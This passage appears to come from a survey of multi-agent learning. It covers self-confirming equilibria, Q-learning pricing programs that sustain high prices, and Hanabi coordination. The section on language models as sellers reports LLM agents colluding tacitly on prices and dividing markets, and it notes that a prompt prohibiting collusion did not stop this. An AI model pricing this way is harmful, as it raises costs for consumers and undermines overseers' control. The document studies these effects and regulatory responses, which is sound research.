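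So a large population makes a belief harmless only if the belief becomes true in the limit, as price-taking does. These sellers greatly overestimate their influence, and the error grows with the number of competitors. Yet each earns 64, compared with 50 for price-takers, because they all make the same mistake and so produce less. If the sellers sometimes varied their output, the data would be inconsistent with their model and play would no longer be self-confirming. It could still be a Berk–Nash equilibrium if their set of models contained no other slope.

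Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, considers players who suspect that all their models are wrong. In one version, such a player judges an action by

the minimum over p of (expected reward under p + penalty for p)

where p ranges over possible descriptions of the opponents' play, and descriptions further from the player's own models carry larger penalties. Formenti proves that more informative feedback shrinks the set of action profiles that can be self-confirming. Greater caution has no such regular effect. Caution can even stop a randomised Nash equilibrium from being self-confirming, since it may break the indifference between actions that randomising requires.

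| Equilibrium | What the belief must match | What may stay wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous uncertainty | The full distribution of the shared variable over time | The agent's own effect on that variable |
| Stationary | The population's long-run average | Fluctuations around the average |
| Empirical-evidence | Signal frequencies, given memory and local state | Older patterns and the agent's own effect |
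| Self-confirming | The feedback that equilibrium play generates | The results of untried actions |
| Berk–Nash | The data, as closely as the agent's models allow | Anything that those models cannot express |
| Nash | The results of every available action | Nothing that affects the choice |

### Learning under weak coupling

Arslan and Yüksel leave open how agents could learn to reach their equilibrium. Hamed and colleagues give a partial answer for empirical-evidence equilibrium, considering agents that repeat three steps together.

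1. Each agent adopts the policy that its current Q-values favour.

2. All policies stay fixed while each agent learns the exact long-run frequencies of its signals.

3. Each agent updates its Q-values once, using those frequencies.

The second step amounts to an endlessly long exploration phase, so the analysis leaves out sampling error.

Convergence depends on a coupling value λ, which measures how far the agents' actions can shift the transition probabilities away from a baseline that ignores actions. If λ is 0, policies have no effect on the signals and each agent faces a fixed problem. If λ is small, a change of policies can shift the signal frequencies only a little. When those frequencies change by at most η, an agent's Q-values eventually change by at most

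η × (number of signals) × (largest reward) / (1 − δ)²

where δ is the discount factor. With two signals, rewards between −1 and 1, and δ = 0.8, a shift of one percentage point can change a Q-value by up to 0.5. If this change is less than half the gap between the best and second-best actions at an equilibrium, agents near that equilibrium keep choosing the equilibrium actions. The frequencies then stop changing, and the Q-values converge. The theorem assumes that an equilibrium with such a gap exists. A second version, in which agents choose better-rated actions more often but not always, doesn't need the gap and reaches an approximate equilibrium.

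The proof can require the coupling to be extremely weak. One of its bounds multiplies λ by the number of combinations of the other agents' memories and local states, which is about 275 billion for 20 agents with two possible memories and two local states each. λ also includes each agent's control over its own local state, so the theorem is of little use for sellers who manage their own stock, even if they hardly affect each other.

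Convergence seems to be much more common than the proof guarantees. Hamed and colleagues simulated two agents in an environment with four states, where the transition probabilities were a weighted average of a part that depended on actions and a fixed part. The agents converged when the action-dependent part had a weight of 90%. At 100%, the second agent's policy cycled, but that agent was nearly indifferent. Given its rewards, it prefers its first action when it expects the first signal with a probability above about 54.8%, and in one situation the equilibrium probability is about 55%. A slight shift in frequencies could reverse its choice, so the cycle may be due as much to this near-tie as to the strength of the coupling.

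### Many sellers reacting alike

Agents in a large population can still be strongly coupled. In a market with a million sellers, no single seller can noticeably move the price, but together they determine it. The result about nearly objective equilibria needs only each agent's individual influence to be small, but learning also depends on their combined influence.

Suppose all the sellers in the earlier example expect the last price to continue. If they start by expecting 8, they produce 8 and the price is 12. They then produce 12 and the price falls to 8, and the cycle repeats forever. Each seller's profit alternates between 64 and 24, for an average of 44. In a large market, a single seller who noticed the pattern could produce 12 when the price was 12 and 8 when it was 8, for an average of 52. Ignoring the others now costs a seller 8 per round, however many sellers there are.

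This cycle is not an equilibrium under beliefs of exogenous uncertainty, because those beliefs would have to include the alternation. If all the sellers anticipated the alternation, they would change their output and it would disappear. So the theorem about large populations still holds, but the sellers never reach a point where it applies.

Slower adjustment solves the problem here. If each seller moves its expected price a tenth of the way towards the latest price, the distance from 10 shrinks by a fifth every round. The more strongly the price responds to total output, the slower the adjustment must be. Moving expectations halfway towards the latest price would take sellers to equilibrium in one step in this market. But if the price were 50 minus four times the average output, which has the same equilibrium at 10, the same rule would make them overshoot, and at first each error would be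 1.5 times as large as the last. Price-takers who don't know how the price arises cannot tell in advance which of these markets they are in.

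## Pricing algorithms: high prices without communication

The price-takers in the previous section each had little influence on the price they faced. But when two shops sell similar goods, each one's profit depends heavily on what the other charges. Both do well if both charge a high price, but either could earn more, at least for a while, by undercutting the other. Human sellers may try to keep prices high through an agreement, which is usually illegal, whereas learning programs can reach similar prices without one.

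Pricing software is already common. In a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling Amazon products, Chen, Mislove and Wilson found that over a third of the sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Some of this software only follows fixed rules, such as matching the lowest competing price, but newer programs learn from their own results.

### Two Q-learning sellers

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that most later work responds to. Two Q-learning programs set prices at the same moment, over and over, in a simulated market. The share of potential customers who buy from seller i is

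q_i = e^(4(2 − p_i)) / (1 + e^(4(2 − p_1)) + e^(4(2 − p_2)))

where p_1 and p_2 are the two prices. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying from neither. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so seller i earns (p_i − 1)q_i per period. If the sellers met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47 and each would earn 0.22. A monopolist who owned both shops would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.34 from each.

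The sellers are given none of this information. Each chooses from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and sees what both charged in the previous period, so its Q-table has 225 states and 3,375 entries. Unlike the learners in the two-state game, the sellers see their rival's past actions, though not its policy. They also have no exploration phases, so both update their tables after every period. Both start by pricing at random and explore less over time. The discount factor is 0.95.

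Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain:

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Nearly all sessions converged, and the average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration rates. In the setting studied most closely, the gain was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

Economists usually call high prices collusive only if a threat of punishment sustains them. To test for such a threat, Calvano and colleagues waited until the sellers' policies had settled, forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period, and then let both follow their policies again. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices typically recovered within five to seven periods. When both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival cut its price to about 1.54. In more than 95% of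 cases, the seller forced to undercut lost more in the price war than it had gained by undercutting.

Two further results also suggest that the threat of punishment kept prices high. The profit gain fell to 16% when the discount factor was 0.35, and it was small when the sellers had no memory of past prices. Punishment cannot work when sellers give little weight to future profits or have no record of past prices. If prices were high only because the programs had learned badly, one would expect them to stay high in these cases too.

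### One high price, two explanations

In a later note, *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) called collusion genuine if sellers keep prices high because undercutting would provoke retaliation, and spurious if they are missing a chance to earn more. In the terms used for the epidemic game, the high price is an objective equilibrium in the first case and at best a subjective one in the second.

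The difference is easy to see in a market with only two prices. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculated one seller's profit in such a market, using the same demand formula.

| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.93 | 0.3375 | 0.1180 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 0.3679 | 0.2229 |

Suppose first that the sellers have no memory and care only about the current period. The low price then earns more whatever the rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to charge it. Now suppose both charged the low price for a long time and then moved to the high price together, perhaps because a common supplier recommended it. Each seller now estimates that the low price earns 0.2229 and the high price earns 0.3375, so by these estimates both are satisfied even at ε = 0. But they observed the low price only when the rival charged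 it too, and undercutting the rival's current price would earn 0.3679.

A seller cannot learn this from one trial. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single undercut raises its estimate for the low price from 0.2229 to 0.2374. If the rival stays at the high price, the seller needs 15 such trials before the low price looks better. Suppose it explores in 2% of periods at first, picks the low price in half of those, and multiplies its exploration rate by 0.998 each period. The expected total number of low-price trials is then 0.01/0.002 = 5, so both sellers will almost certainly charge the high price forever.

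Because the sellers soon stop trying the low price, this is closer to a self-confirming equilibrium than to a subjective Q-equilibrium.

Now suppose the sellers have a one-period memory and a discount factor of 0.95, and each charges the high price if both charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise. Den Boer and colleagues call this policy win-stay, lose-shift. (Here the name refers to a pricing policy, not the satisficing rule for revising policies.) A seller who undercuts gains 0.0304 immediately. In the next period both charge the low price, which costs the undercutter 0.1146, and then both return to the high price. Undercutting therefore loses money at any discount factor above about 0.27, and the high price is an objective equilibrium. A regulator who saw only the prices could not distinguish this market from the previous one.

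Both situations occur in simulations. Den Boer and colleagues ran the Q-learning algorithm 1,000 times in the two-price market. Both sellers ended up with win-stay, lose-shift in 41% of runs, and with grim trigger, which charges the low price forever after an undercut, in 2.4%. In another 3.6%, both sellers always charged the low price. In the remaining 53%, the two final policies did not form an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a large part of the high pricing came from pairs of policies that did not form an equilibrium.

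They also showed that a forced price cut can mislead. Suppose Ann and Bob each charge the low price only after a period in which Ann alone charged it. If someone forces Ann to undercut, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. Ann loses from the cut, as she would under a punishment scheme. But she never responds when Bob undercuts her, so Bob could keep undercutting and earn 0.3679 forever. Forcing Bob to undercut would reveal this, but with 15 prices a seller has so many possible deviations that a few forced cuts cannot rule out a profitable one.

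### Learning design and exploration

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found high prices among Q-learning sellers that could not punish rivals or had no reason to, because they had no memory or valued only current profit. These sellers began with very high estimates of what each price would earn. Whenever a seller tried a price, it earned less than it had estimated, so it lowered that estimate and moved on to another. This process can stop before the seller has learned that undercutting is more profitable.

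Prices fell to competitive levels when Asker and colleagues let short-sighted sellers update their estimates for every price in each period, by calculating what the prices they didn't choose would have earned. In the two-price example without memory, this kind of updating would end the high price even if neither seller experimented. The estimate for the low price would rise every period and overtake the estimate for the high price after 15 periods. Both sellers would then switch permanently to the low price, and each one's profit would fall from 0.3375 to 0.2229.

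In their 2023 reply, Calvano and colleagues attributed the high prices to the high starting estimates. They simulated a market with a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2, and replaced these estimates with random exploration. Sellers without memory then almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. They also pointed out that the faster method doesn't learn from experience alone, because a seller needs information about demand to calculate what other prices would have earned.

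According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attribute seemingly collusive outcomes to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. For any number of sellers and any finite set of prices, the paper also gives conditions under which high prices persist once experimentation ends, and a lower bound on the probability that they emerge. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites simulations in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude at all.

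But both the amount and the timing of exploration matter. In the 2020 experiment, profit gains tended to be largest when sellers explored extensively before settling. Den Boer and colleagues found a similar pattern with two prices. When exploration faded very slowly, 55% of pairs ended in one of the two equilibria with punishment, compared with 1% when it faded 10,000 times faster. A constant exploration rate of 10% also led to much less collusion. Sellers that experiment for a long time and then stop can find a punishment scheme and keep it, but a rival that never stops experimenting keeps disrupting cooperation. So too little exploration explains some high prices, but probably not those of the pairs that explored longest.

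### Testing the punishment in 2026

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran the most thorough test so far in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the original 15-price market, froze their policies, and then forced one seller in each pair to undercut the other. As in earlier tests, the rival responded by lowering its price in 1,013 pairs, and the undercut was unprofitable in 92% of them.

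They then calculated each seller's best plan against its partner's frozen policy. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than the seller's own policy. Both sellers were playing a best response in only one pair. The partner's reaction therefore deters a seller from undercutting once and then returning to its old policy, but it doesn't deter a seller that plans several moves ahead.

This seems to conflict with the 2020 results, in which about half of the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium and sellers fell short of a best response by only 0.2% on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier figure measures the gain from changing one price and then following the old policy again. If so, both figures can be right, because a seller can gain little from any single change but a lot from a series of them. If the earlier figure covered complete plans, the two results conflict, and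 differences in training may explain why. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after 2 million periods and restarted play every 10,000. They also trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, and the best plan still gained 10.4%, though five pairs is a very small sample.

Further tests suggest that the return to high prices isn't specifically a response to cheating. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller to raise its price, the rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had reported this earlier, and in 2023 Calvano and colleagues called it puzzling but compatible with genuine collusion, since grim trigger also punishes any departure from the agreed price. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, play ended at the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 states, so in those pairs any disturbance would have led back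 there, whatever its cause.

The policies also worked poorly with other partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on an index from 0 (the competitive price) to 1 (the monopoly price). The index was 0.67 for sellers that had trained together and 0.13 for frozen sellers from different runs. In the 2020 experiment, the profit gain of re-matched sellers that kept learning fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

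Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the typical outcome as a self-confirming equilibrium, and their best-response calculation is strong evidence for that. Either seller could gain 17.5% by switching to a best response, so the pair is not at an objective equilibrium by any strict standard. Still, the sellers react in a way that makes the most obvious deviation unprofitable, which the memoryless sellers in the two-price example could not do.

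The number of available prices also matters. In the 2026 study, the index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200, with the same amount of training. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, studied sellers that take turns setting prices. With few prices, they could reach collusive equilibria, but as the number of prices grew, they increasingly ended in price cycles that stayed above the competitive level.

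### Whether sellers would wait that long

Q-learners take a long time to reach these outcomes. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, the algorithms took 850,000 periods on average to settle, which would be about eight years if sellers changed prices every five minutes.

Den Boer and colleagues add that the sellers' objective gives almost no weight to such distant profits. At a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 165 periods contributes less than 0.1% of total discounted profit, and during those first 165 periods the sellers price almost entirely at random. Random pricing is profitable here because most of the 15 prices are above the competitive one.

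A real firm would not discount so steeply. Firms care about next month, and 165 five-minute periods last less than 14 hours. But raising the discount factor does not solve the problem. In the two-price market, the share of pairs that reached an equilibrium with punishment fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the time scale was an open issue. They noted that profits begin to rise long before the sellers settle, and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. The re-matching results suggest that such training would help less against an unfamiliar competitor. In 2023 they cited work by Frick in which a different kind of reinforcement learner learned to collude much faster.

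The published version of *Artificial Collusion* also objects that both sellers in the simulations use the same algorithm, with the same settings and set of prices, and start at the same moment. Firms might need an explicit agreement to arrange all this. It is also unclear how many firms use Q-learning, and the 2025 review found little evidence that it is widespread in pricing.

### German petrol stations

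Evidence from real markets avoids these doubts about realism but provides less information about mechanisms. In the best-known study, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu examined petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. Because stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt.

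In their 2020 working paper, adopting the software raised margins by 9% on average, but only for stations with competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted it and rose by 28% when both did. According to Lee's summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), in the published 2024 version, margins in local duopolies also rose after both firms had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

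The results point to weaker competition between programs, because software that simply helped each station judge its customers better should also benefit a lone adopter or a station without competitors. They don't show whether the programs punished undercutting or had merely stopped trying it, and Calvano and colleagues noted in 2023 that field studies typically can't distinguish the two.

Simpler software could also raise prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that programs can reach high prices without any punishment, just by estimating demand with a wrong model and then choosing the best price under that model. For example, the model might leave out competitors' prices. When two shops raise their prices at about the same time, each loses fewer customers than if it had raised its price alone. A program that ignores the other shop's price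 therefore underestimates how much its customers care about price, and it raises the price again.

### Language models as sellers

Learning time is not a problem for language models, because they enter the market already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents into essentially the same market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, and notes it had written to itself. The agents could not communicate and were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation and without being given the demand formula.

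Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each, and prices rose well above the competitive level under both. One prompt included a repeated instruction to avoid anything that undermined profitability. The other included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. The first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits, although neither prompt suggested colluding. In an August 2026 update, Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

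The agents' notes suggested a reason. Some contained warnings against starting a price war, and these were more common under the prompt that produced higher prices. To check whether the notes affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the next price by 0.039 on average, while inserting a plan to undercut lowered it by 0.038. These effects are modest, since the monopoly price is 0.925 above cost. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but the opposite effects suggest that the content of the inserted sentence mattered.

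It is less clear that the feared price war would have happened. Under the prompt with higher prices, when a rival's previous price was 1.00 lower, a seller's price was 0.10 lower on average, and about half of any change in the seller's own price carried over to the next period. If the seller responded to a lasting cut in the same way, its price would eventually fall by about a fifth of the cut. A rival at the monopoly price could then drop to 1.66 permanently and earn roughly 0.39 per period instead of 0.34. These figures come from ordinary price fluctuations, and a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. If it didn't, the agents were avoiding price cuts because of a belief they rarely tested.

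Models behave very differently from one another in the same market. In October 2026, Lee published results from a four-seller version that used the cheapest current model from each of four providers, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each combination of models played 20 runs of 200 periods.

| All four sellers use | Profit gain over competition, as a share of the monopoly gain |
|---|---|
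| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | None |

The GPT sellers were not competing harder. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level, where they lost too many customers, and never settled.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets with Gemini sellers had higher profits than one would expect from the same models on their own, because Gemini started and settled at the highest prices. But Gemini earned less than DeepSeek and Claude when they shared a market, because those two priced a few cents below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini cut its price after only about one in five new undercuts. High prices in these markets therefore depended partly on a seller that usually didn't cut its price when undercut, which is neither strong punishment nor a best response by every seller.

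Language models can also divide a market between them. In a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, two firms chose how much of two products to supply, and each withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and tested ways to prevent this result. Lee reports that a prompt prohibiting collusion did not reduce it, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

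### Similar prices without an agreement

Competition law treats these outcomes differently from a cartel. As of October 2026, Lee describes existing antitrust law as generally requiring an agreement. Two petrol station owners who fix a price by telephone break the law, but they generally do not if each watches the other's sign and decides not to undercut it. It is still disputed how far the law can apply to programs that arrive at the same result, and who would be liable when no human intended to collude.

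Calvano and colleagues wrote in 2020 that authorities have been lenient toward silent coordination partly because they thought it was very hard for humans to achieve, and partly because good remedies are hard to devise. The researchers suggested that software might make enforcement easier in one respect, since a court can demand a pricing program and test it in a simulated market.

The right target for such a test depends on whether pricing programs punish undercutting, which is disputed. If a program does retaliate, investigators could try to detect and prohibit the retaliation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no retaliation rule to prohibit, and suggest disrupting the pairing instead, for example through retraining or the entry of a new competitor. The effect might be temporary, because sellers that keep learning can coordinate again. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* advises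 agencies to concentrate on firms that use software to carry out a cartel agreement or write software with collusive intent.

Language models make intent harder to establish. A shopkeeper can give a model an innocent instruction, and when Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether such an instruction would lead to collusion, its answer was no. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a company doesn't have a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. His statement puts pressure on firms to examine their software, but it does not make similar prices illegal in themselves.

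Even a rule that did not require an agreement would need a way to determine which seller was responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, a rule against whoever raised the price first would apply mainly to Gemini's user, who earned less from the high prices than the users of Claude and DeepSeek.

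## Hanabi partners: neural networks trained apart and then paired

The pricing programs in the previous section learned while they were selling. Developers usually train a neural network first and then deploy it with fixed weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Neither stage fits the satisficing theorems well, because a network in training keeps adjusting even when it is already doing well, and after deployment it keeps the same policy even when it is doing badly.

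### Learners that never settle for good enough

Most training uses gradient steps. In a policy gradient method, an agent estimates how its expected reward would change if it made each action slightly more likely, then shifts its policy slightly toward higher reward. An independent learner can do this from its own experience. But the rule has no tolerance ε, so the policy moves whenever any improvement seems available.

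Matching pennies shows how this can prevent convergence. Let p and q again be the matcher's and mismatcher's chances of showing heads. If both players take a gradient step at the same time with learning rate η, then

new p = p + 2η(2q − 1)

new q = q − 2η(2p − 1)

Each gradient step multiplies the pair's distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + 16η²), which is more than 1. Suppose both players show heads 52% of the time. Each is within 0.05 of a best response, so satisficing players with ε = 0.1 would stop there. Gradient players with a learning rate of η = 0.01 circle the equilibrium about once every 157 steps and drift outwards. After about 3,600 steps they reach the edge of the policy space, and from then on each player's policy swings between always showing heads and always showing tails.

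Over a full circle, each player's average policy is close to 50% heads, but neither player plays that average policy. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021) point out in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* that averaging also relies on convexity, which stochastic games lack.

They proved that unequal learning rates help in two-player zero-sum stochastic games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The fast player stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect learns which policy does best against a strong opponent. In matching pennies, if the matcher's learning rate is a hundredth of the mismatcher's and both are small, the matcher's chance of playing heads ends up moving between about 45% and 55%, while the mismatcher's still swings between 0 and 100%.

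The theorem has the same asymmetry. It guarantees only that the slow player's policies are close to equilibrium on average over training. It also requires both players to keep exploring and to agree beforehand who will be slow. For an accuracy of 0.1, its formulas make the fast player's learning rate about 30,000 times the slow player's, ignoring constant factors.

More recent methods don't need this agreement. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Zhang (2026) has both players follow the same rule, which adds a penalty for very unlikely actions and weakens it as their value estimates improve. The players' current policies then converge to equilibrium, although neither player sees the other's actions. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds, compared with more than 500 times under the best earlier guarantee of this kind. The main condition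 is that every state stays reachable whatever policies the players use.

### Where gradient learners converge with more than two agents

Gradient steps also work when the agents' interests align. In a Markov potential game, if one agent changes its policy and the others don't, that agent's value changes by exactly as much as a shared function Φ. Agents that each follow the gradient of their own value are therefore all following the gradient of Φ, even if they know nothing about each other. Games in which every agent receives the same reward are Markov potential games.

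*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proved that agents taking simultaneous, independent gradient steps reach an ε-equilibrium in Markov potential games. Halving ε takes about four times as many steps with exact gradients. With gradients estimated from play, it takes 64 times as many, and the agents must keep exploring. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reduced the factor for estimated gradients from 64 to 32. It also identified gradient rules that converge in both zero-sum and cooperative games, so the players don't need to know which kind they are playing.

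The steps must be small because simultaneous jumps to best responses can still cycle, as *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) notes. The potential function can also have several peaks. The game in the three-action table near the beginning has three, and convergence to any of them satisfies the theorem.

Independent learning can also work in some large populations. In *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*, Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2023) studied agents that each see only their own state, actions and rewards. Each agent learns by gradient-type steps, with a bonus that typically favours randomised policies. The agents approach a Nash equilibrium of the game that includes this bonus. The remaining error is proportional to 1/√N for N agents, so quadrupling the number of agents halves it.

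This is an objective equilibrium, whereas the theorem behind the epidemic game guaranteed only a subjective one. The stronger result requires stronger conditions, namely that rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the make-up of the population, and that the population settles into stable proportions whenever everyone keeps the same policy. Once those proportions are stable, an agent misses little by seeing only its own state.

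The hardness results for stochastic games still apply outside such classes. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) extends them to independent learners under a standard type of complexity assumption.

Most of these proofs concern policies stored as tables, but neural networks have often done better than the theory guarantees. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, cite earlier work in which independent PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, learned to play several cooperative benchmarks well. In their own runs of two-player Hanabi, independent PPO agents averaged 24.51 points out of a possible 25 when playing with the partners they trained with.

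### Good conventions that clash

Forkel and colleagues illustrate the problem with strangers in a small game. Both players receive the reward shown.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player plays A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Player plays B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Player plays C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One training run may settle on A and another on B. Both results are equilibria worth 2. If a developer pairs a player from one run with a player from the other, they earn −2. Each could gain 4 by switching to the partner's action, so the pair is far from equilibrium. Satisficing players would start searching again, but networks with fixed weights will keep earning −2. If half of all runs settle on A and half on B, players paired at random from different runs will average 0, although they could have earned 1 by playing C.

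So even if agents converge to an equilibrium within each training run, agents from different runs may not be in equilibrium with each other. Two-player zero-sum games are an exception. In matching pennies, for example, any equilibrium policy for the matcher forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the mismatcher, even if the two come from different runs. Cooperative games generally lack this property, and so does the pricing game, where high prices mostly disappeared when sellers were re-matched.

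Researchers measure the effect by comparing self-play, an agent's score with its training partner, with cross-play, its score with agents from other runs. For two runs X and Y of a two-player game, the cross-play score is

½ ( J(X₁, Y₂) + J(Y₁, X₂) )

where J is the expected return and X₁ is the policy that run X produced for the first seat.

### Hanabi and Other-Play

In Hanabi, players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5. They score a point for each card they place. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. A player can use a turn and one of a limited number of hint tokens to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The team loses a life when someone plays a card out of order, and the third mistake ends the game.

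Hints are scarce, so players benefit from giving them extra meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) suggests, for example, that two players could agree that "blue" means "play your leftmost card". This works very well within a training run, but another run might attach that meaning to "red" or to no hint.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) showed how much such codes hurt play between agents trained apart. The researchers trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using several network designs and random starting points, and then paired agents trained with the same method.

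| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard, with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Standard agents lost almost all of their score when paired with an agent trained separately. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

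Other-Play removes the advantage of such codes by using the game's symmetries. Swapping the names of the colours doesn't change Hanabi, so there are 120 equivalent versions of every game. During training, each agent sees the colours under its own random relabelling. What one agent calls blue may look red to its partner, and a special meaning for blue no longer gets through. Formally, the agents maximise

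the average over relabellings φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with the colours renamed.

A game with ten levers shows how this affects an agent's choices. Two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but when paired with agents from a separate training run, they match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Other-Play agents choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest. Hu and colleagues also proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better with a different learning rule, as long as the labels carry no shared meaning. Two designers who both use Other-Play are then at an equilibrium in their choice of training method, even though they never compare policies.

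Other-Play does not prevent every private code. An agent can still give all colour hints the same secret meaning, as one did in the experiment by using any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The method also requires the designer to know the game's symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoided this requirement in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* by training a series of agents, each of which learns to play with the one at the level below. The agents in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) discover usable symmetries for themselves.

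Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. People averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a published agent trained by ordinary self-play. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents from other runs of its own method, so a high cross-play score doesn't guarantee a high score with people.

### Randomness in place of symmetries

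By 2025, ordinary gradient training could produce compatible Hanabi agents without any knowledge of the game's symmetries. Forkel and colleagues gave independent PPO a much larger bonus for keeping its actions random during training. After training, they had each agent always take its most probable action.

The small game above shows why this can work. Against a partner who chooses at random, A and B are each worth 1/3 and C is worth 1. With a weak bonus, a chance tilt towards A makes A more attractive to the partner too, and the tilt grows. A strong bonus keeps pulling both players back towards random play, so C still looks best in every run. Forkel and colleagues proved that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policies when policies are stored as tables and training follows exact gradients in infinitesimal steps.

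In two-player Hanabi, the larger bonus raised the score with strangers from 15.45 to 24.45, and the score with training partners fell by only 0.03. With four players, the score with strangers went from 0.31 to 24.10.

But some games require an agent to rely on its partner, and randomness makes partners less reliable. Suppose Alice sees a pet and Bob must guess whether it is a cat or a dog, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by switching a lamp on or off, but they have no agreed code. She can also give up points to show Bob the pet, or quit for 1 point. If she must give up 3 points, agents trained with a large enough bonus learn to show the pet and earn 7. If she must give up 8, a correct guess would still earn them 2, but Alice learns to quit because Bob is too random during training to name the pet reliably even when he can see it. Something similar seems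 to happen in Yokai, a cooperative game about sorting face-down cards, where the gap between partners and strangers closed only when the agents had become too random to learn much.

### Language models as partners

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* by Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), language models' general knowledge often didn't help them in such games. In the paper's version of the pet game, showing the pet takes 5 points off the score but guarantees the remaining 5. Different models paired together averaged well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro switched the lamp on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 read the same signal as a dog and called this "the natural convention". GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It then showed the pet about 5% of the time instead of 75%, and otherwise switched the lamp on for both animals, so Bob couldn't tell which it was.

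Hayler and colleagues helped the agents by giving them all a written principle, which was to avoid any signalling code that they could swap for an equally good one. The agents then consistently showed the pet. But in games where partners could have built up a convention during play, the same principle led them to keep choosing the safe option.

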